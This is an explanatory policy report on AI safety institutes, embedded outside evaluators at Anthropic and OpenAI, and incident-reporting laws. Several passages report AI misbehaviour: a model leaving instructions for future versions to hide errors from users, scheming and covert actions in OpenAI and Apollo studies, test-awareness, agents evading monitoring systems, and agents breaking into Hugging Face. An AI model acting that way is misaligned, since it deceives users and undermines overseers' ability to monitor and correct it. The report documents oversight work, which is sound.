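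The benchmark appeared twenty months after the February 2025 announcement, by which time most of the models current at the announcement had successors. But work did not necessarily begin on the day of the announcement, and the American centre changed its name twice in the meantime. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of national security risks, while Scale contributed the capacity to build tests. Scale might have produced a different benchmark sooner on its own, but it would have been less useful to officials.

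Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could repeat the process in any other field the government cared about. The time needed for a second benchmark would help show whether the first took 20 months mostly because the partnership was new or because the process itself is slow. The partners have kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This keeps the test reliable but stops other researchers from building on it freely.

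### How AISI lost access and partly regained it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to American bodies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of the Commons committee in a letter that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

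The problem affected a second developer three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two further GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that the government followed this policy with every new frontier model.

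AISI regained access in October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan credited the recovery to conversations with the Americans and a long relationship built on trust. He also said that a country that relies on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

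The record here offers little support for the theory that an institute risks its access when it criticises a developer. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic let it keep testing models for months afterwards. Those findings were hardly unwelcome, though, since the industry was already advertising how powerful the new models were. The threat to AISI's access came from a foreign government with more influence over the developers than Britain had, a risk the theory mostly ignores. AISI's friendly relations with Anthropic and OpenAI could not protect it. A British law requiring access before release would have given AISI a stronger claim, but the companies would then have had to choose between obeying that law and complying with a White House request.

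The dispute also produced an unplanned comparison, because AISI tested Astra before release but did not test Mythos 5.1. Two models from different companies are too few to show whether testing reduced the faults that appeared after release. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, who were less likely to misuse it.

AISI soon spoke more openly about the limits of safety research. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, set out the directors' view of the growing risks. In extracts published in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this. They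 wrote more firmly that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

The letter bears on the hardest meaning of "faster", whether safety is keeping up with capability. AISI can measure capability, and had found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and later models were improving faster still. There is no similar figure for safety techniques, so after three years of joint testing AISI still had to rely on its directors'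 judgement for that half of the comparison.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that AISI published the letter because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to. He also asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so cooperation remained voluntary. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to open up willingly and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

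### Confidential testing in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks developers to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order works. Security agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and a model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for access to the model before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

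The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the federation's article, Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch errors. Liu recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. They already have secure premises and staff, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that this step would take time and resources. It would probably slow individual tests, but it could prevent a mistaken threshold from misdirecting all of them.

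The administration finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. As of September, outsiders could not tell what standards it contained, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say that a test took place. Almost all the public evidence of how the testing went comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

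It is reasonable to keep parts of such a system secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and some questions might help an attacker. But neither concern requires the government to hide which models it has tested, how long the tests took or how many faults developers repaired. This information would show whether the arrangement speeds up safety work.

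CAISI takes part in this framework, but its position became less secure during 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that the centre's director was dismissed in April within days of being hired, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. In August Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

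CNA, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made.

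This is a reasonable argument given what happened in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. Technical staff who sit near decision-makers are harder to overlook. But a White House committed to winning a race with China has reasons to play down a finding that would delay an American release. The choice of new managers also matters, because Cairncross heads the office that reportedly asked developers to keep their models from AISI. CAISI's staff would answer to an official who was already deciding which other testers got access.

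Britain has brought its institute close to political power as well. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025, splitting her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Unlike CAISSI, AISI has continued to publish. Critics of the American move would have a weaker case if CAISSI resumed its reports, because outsiders could then check whether its findings had changed. The Associated Press observed that government researchers who crash-test cars share their data with the public.

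The administration's other recent step leaves more of the checking to companies. On 3 December officials met developers that had signed a voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also said their independent board committees would aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

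### Evaluation by legal right in the European Union

The EU's AI Office does much of the same technical work as the British and American institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that the office has its own AI safety unit and focuses on evaluating general-purpose models, but also regulates the market.

Since August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce its rules on those models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers can refuse an agreement or access under the British and American arrangements, but they can't lawfully refuse in the EU. If the evaluation finds a risk,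 the office can also require the developer to reduce it.

The Act covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it doesn't clearly entitle the AI Office to test a model before release, when the voluntary agreements are most useful. A formal demand may also fail to produce the informal explanations that AISI's staff get from daily contact with developers. By early December 2026 the EU had held these enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether compelled evaluations find more faults than voluntary ones or get them fixed sooner.

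### Whether close contact weakens the appetite for rules

Some critics worry more about how friendly relations affect lawmaking than about any single test. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Nine mentioned information management, meaning control over what officials learn.

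Joint testing lets developers do at least two of these things. They choose what access to give, which partly determines the faults that institutes study. Still, the interviews recorded what experts believed about AI policy in general and did not measure whether governments with testing agreements passed weaker laws than those without.

Britain is the obvious place to look for the effect. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had introduced no such bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Meanwhile, its relations with developers had become warmer. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for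 Change* announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's closer ties with defence while AI companies were selling their models for national security work. In 2026 a letter published by UK Parliament raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying job.

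None of this proves that testing agreements delayed the bill. The LabourList article, which called for much stricter rules, attributed the delay to competing priorities. TIME's explanation was that Britain has a small AI industry compared with America's, and its government doesn't want to antagonise companies that could expand it or leave. That incentive would exist even if AISI had never tested a model, and it may explain both the friendly agreements and the lack of a law.

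Defenders of the institutes say that governments need to understand the technology before they can regulate it, and can't learn enough from outside. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in Munich in February 2025 that AISI's work was rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies. Sunak told The Star that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", and saw AISI as the way to stop them doing so. By early 2025, AISI was also working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation, which suggests that it did not oppose rules.

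Events in late November 2026 are evidence against capture, if capture means that industry persuades officials to leave it alone. AISI's directors told the prime minister in writing that existing safety techniques might not be good enough, and he responded by calling for international guardrails. Anthropic, one of the institute's closest partners, also asked for more regulation. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted American law to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt a model too powerful to contain.

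The experts in Wei and colleagues' study, however, worried that a company that helps set the agenda could support regulation while steering it towards rules it can easily meet. Anthropic, for example, had already committed to accepting outside evaluators, so complying with a law that required them would be easier for it than for a competitor that had made no such commitment. A developer's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of the rule's quality, though this doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

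Irving conceded part of the critics' case when he described the voluntary system to TIME. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he said, adding that this was hard to avoid when everything depended on consent. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. Those calling for regulation disagree about AISI's role. LabourList's contributor wanted to make AISI the regulator, so that the people who understand the models would also have the power to act. The Commons committee proposed a separate regulator to issue orders, which would leave AISI's researchers free to keep working closely with developers.

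## Case records of outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Government institutes mostly test models shortly before release, when training is nearly over. In 2026, several private evaluation groups began working inside AI companies, where they could also study how a developer trains a model and how its staff use it. None of these evaluators yet has quite as much access as an employee, and in each case the developer chose whom to admit.

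### Why a finished model doesn't show enough

Developers used to bring in outside evaluators just before a public launch. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, people in the field consider this too late, because a model can pick up dangerous behaviour during training and employees can put it to risky uses before any customer sees it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, had already argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate way to manage those risks, according to its *Updates*.

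OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators with only the finished model could easily have missed this. With the training records, they could have found out when the behaviour began and what the developer was rewarding at the time.

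A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment on scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Working with Apollo Research, a group that specialises in studying scheming, OpenAI trained two models to reason about a set of rules against it before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But OpenAI warned that models were getting better at recognising when they were being evaluated, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) concluded that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's inner workings.

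Outside evaluators can answer some questions only with company records. In TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of a model that does well in a test of whether it resists being shut down. The developer may have trained it specifically to do well in that test, and an outsider needs the training data to find out. Harm also depends on what the company does, such as whether it monitors its agents and how it responds to a warning, so METR's proposed method for investigating an incident includes interviews with employees as well as transcripts of what the model did, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

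Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders ever will, but argues that recognising scheming takes different skills from building models, and that developers have little commercial reason to acquire them. A specialist group can gather these skills and use them at several companies. It can also read material that a developer would never publish and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's own claims more believable. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal across the industry, because a group whose only customer is one cooperative developer can't spread its costs.

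Even with better access, evaluators rely on a science that is still young. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford University, said they become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

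### From Amodei's pledge to OpenAI's agreements

METR's history shows how little access evaluators once had. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. After testing GPT-4, the team said it would need the final version of the model and the chance to train it further before it could reliably judge the risks.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with employee-level access. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work.

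The pledge became part of a wider agreement on 29 September, when President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

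The companies and evaluators then negotiated the details. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced the next day that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on, a person familiar with them told Reuters.

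Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't send away, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

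Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's, and in October METR was the only group in that tier.

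OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and will assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for reading the internal workings of models, will help debug training runs.

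### What the evaluators may see and publish

The table sets the two main arrangements from the autumn beside two earlier, shorter studies.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One person from each group | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time | Six | Six |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | From October 2026 | Four months |
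| Materials | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Data on unreleased models and computing power, staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Internal systems and staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, relevant code and training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| Questions | Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, with a preset scope for interviews | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Four claims agreed with OpenAI |
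| Payment | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR planned to use its own funds | — |
| Right to publish | A broad summary only | Yes, after redaction | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | By OpenAI, and the evaluators could not say where | Any non-public information, but METR could say so | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

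Apollo's agreement is the most precisely defined of the longer ones. Its four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. One of two reports will cover the incentives that training creates, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms, under which both reports will also list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

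The rule on conversations with employees matters most for ordinary research. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team ignored a monitor's warning for a week. Apollo can use this if it finds the warning in the logs, but if no log exists and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers will learn only that the company withheld an attestation. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company the most control over what is published when there are few written records.

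Anthropic's staff can speak more freely to METR, sharing information outside the excluded categories as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Theory suggests that this kind of informal contact will bring out odd results that nobody has yet explained.

METR's agreement with OpenAI also gives it more freedom than Apollo has. It can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns, though only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, and it will publish some of those findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's arrangement could still speed up fixes more than the other three, because the people who receive the findings can act on them immediately, but it will inform the public less.

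Outside evaluators' publication rights can narrow from one project to the next. Developers participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-level report. A few months later, METR and Redwood accepted much stricter publication terms for their work at OpenAI. METR seems to have accepted less freedom to publish in exchange for a closer look at the company's systems.

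### What evaluators have found so far

The results published so far come mostly from studies that began before the autumn agreements. Two of these studies tested the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found ways for agents to hide actions or get around security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting safeguards in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

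This is fairly good evidence that access inside a company can speed up the discovery of faults. Customers never interact with the monitoring system, so an outsider testing the model through a chat window could not have found these weaknesses. The evidence is less precise about how quickly they were repaired. The exercise ended on 11 August and OpenAI had announced the patches by 22 October, so the repairs may have taken anything from hours to about ten weeks. OpenAI was also expanding the system at the time, and its own engineers might have found some of the flaws in the process.

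Other developers learned less from the exercise than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while the public got a summary. But METR had now attacked monitoring systems at two competing companies, and its staff could use their general experience from one at the other without revealing either company's secrets. Apollo expects shared specialists to help the whole field in this way, although nobody has measured how much knowledge spreads through them.

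METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

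That estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken them.

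Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from public data, because it relied on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. Like AISI's figures on cyber tasks, however, the study measures capability but not safeguards.

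The evaluation also left two Anthropic researchers with less time for their own work. Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that these two, the employees it worked with most closely, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. They met the evaluators frequently and spent substantial time collecting data and commenting on the analysis. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they gave it more detail, and a team that had only received the files would probably have reached a worse answer.

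Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The race model discussed earlier offers some support for his argument, since developers who learn how close their rivals are may cut back on safety. Yet METR did publish the overall rate, from which rivals can already learn a good deal about Anthropic's progress.

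Secrecy prevents other researchers from testing METR's reasoning or building on it. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The November report went some way towards her ideal, because METR could at least describe the kinds of evidence that were missing and say that its conclusions depended on them.

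METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it partly disagreed with its host. METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

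METR has not yet lost access for publishing something unwelcome. OpenAI signed the November agreement with METR after METR had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. This is some evidence that evaluators need not flatter developers to be invited back. But both companies had just promised the White House that they would accept outsiders, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the agreements. Excluding a well-known critic would have been unusually embarrassing for either company.

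### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements and thinks the company chose good partners, but says the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the promise. The accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to provide. Mowshowitz writes that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

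The terms of Apollo's access support this criticism. OpenAI limits the access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. An employee investigating the same problem could normally ask a colleague in another team without first getting that colleague approved.

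In OpenAI's defence, it called the agreements a first phase and expects to arrange further embedded work. It says assessors may receive resources including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with engineers, depending on the evaluation. It also agreed not to hide information only because it is unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. Anthropic's arrangement has gaps too, since METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

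Judging by the terms announced in November, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet matched Altman's pledge. The next round of agreements will provide better evidence of whether it has abandoned the pledge. The narrow scope may do little to slow research if the four claims turn out to be the right ones. It will matter more if Apollo finds something unexpected in a model or period the agreement excludes.

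### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported in October. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

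OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work. The agreements it signed the following month are consistent with that statement, although they don't show why it dismissed the three.

Both accounts could be accurate. An employee can break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something useful, particularly if no contract yet states what evaluators may know. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the disclosures were reckless or whether OpenAI applied the rule selectively.

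The dismissals' effect on other staff could matter more for research than the reasons for them. If Balesni is right that his colleagues are afraid, engineers will hesitate to mention small oddities to the newly arrived assessors. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a clear rule about what employees may tell assessors, as Anthropic has done with its comparison to a colleague in alignment risk.

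### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture's role raised a different worry, about conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that does could lose that business, as well as its fee, if it publishes a damaging report.

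Accenture does not clearly meet Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it could probably withstand losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small group with two or three customers. But the two companies' joint business still gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic's products to look good.

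Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It said it would pay Accenture because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A firm of Accenture's size can supply staff much faster than a non-profit can recruit them. Its engineers may well find faults and help repair them, which would speed up research even if the public doubts their independence. Anthropic would need an evaluator with less of a conflict of interest to persuade sceptics that it had fixed the faults.

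Commercial ties also complicate OpenAI's choices. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several developers. That makes Goodfire less dependent on OpenAI than a subsidiary would be, but also gives it a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied as a customer.

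### Money and people

METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor. METR discloses that it does accept access and free use of models from developers. That is a smaller dependence than a fee, but losing these benefits would make much of an evaluator's research harder and more expensive.

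Donations have allowed METR to afford its policy of refusing fees from the AI companies it evaluates. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing fees is not enough to make an auditor independent, because it must also be able to publish an unfavourable report without losing future business. Donations make an auditor less dependent on that business, though few evaluators can raise as much as METR.

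Staff are harder to find than money. METR employs fewer than 50 people full-time, while the leading developers employ thousands. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years. METR's study of Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of 2.5 people for eleven weeks, took only about half a person-year. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its effort keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever it has no time to read. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice with them.

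Krell's objection is strong against certifying a whole company as safe but weaker against looking for particular faults, since two people found serious weaknesses at OpenAI in three weeks. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who commented alongside Krell, thought Anthropic's move was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards outside assessment as a supplement to a company's internal safety work, and with current staffing it could hardly be more than that.

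Using the same few groups at every company also concentrates risk. Developers worry that evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, one involving the theft of a key for using public models. It believes that no sensitive information leaked. Stricter security would reassure developers, but some measures slow the work down, such as the escorts for every visit and the devices that never leave the premises, which OpenAI required in the summer.

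### Laws that would make audits a duty

State and federal lawmakers want to settle some of these questions for the companies. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One sets up a framework for these organisations, and the other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. A registry helps the public see who claims to be an auditor, but by itself it doesn't require any developer to give one access. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using independent verification organisations.

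The FRONTIER Act, which is still before Congress, relies on the same kind of organisation. In June 2025, Fathom, a policy non-profit, published a scheme under which the government would license verification organisations, and it later helped draft the bill's language. OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors that it supported this provision, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement to state ones.

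Licensing would address the main worry about the voluntary agreements. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, warned that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue may start "rubber-stamping" their work to stay in favour. A licence that a public body can withdraw would give evaluators a reason to be strict. Like Clark and Hadfield's market for private regulators, though, the scheme would be weakened by having so few frontier developers as clients.

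If companies must hire an auditor, the auditor also needs something definite to check. Cotra argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor could already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported incidents when it should have. Certifying that a model is safe would require methods that researchers are still developing, partly through access that developers currently grant or refuse as they choose.

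## Incident reports and supervised trials as evidence from AI in use

An auditor can check whether a developer reported its incidents on time only if rules specify which incidents count and when they must be reported. The European Union and California now have such rules, New York's start in January 2027, and Australia is drafting its own.

These rules are meant to reveal problems with AI systems in use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn from the harms that occur. They expected that existing agencies could act on many of the incident reports without new powers over AI.

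### What developers must report, and how soon

| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | No routine publication |
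| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" by setting specific deadlines. Developers that signed it have two days from learning that their model was involved to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

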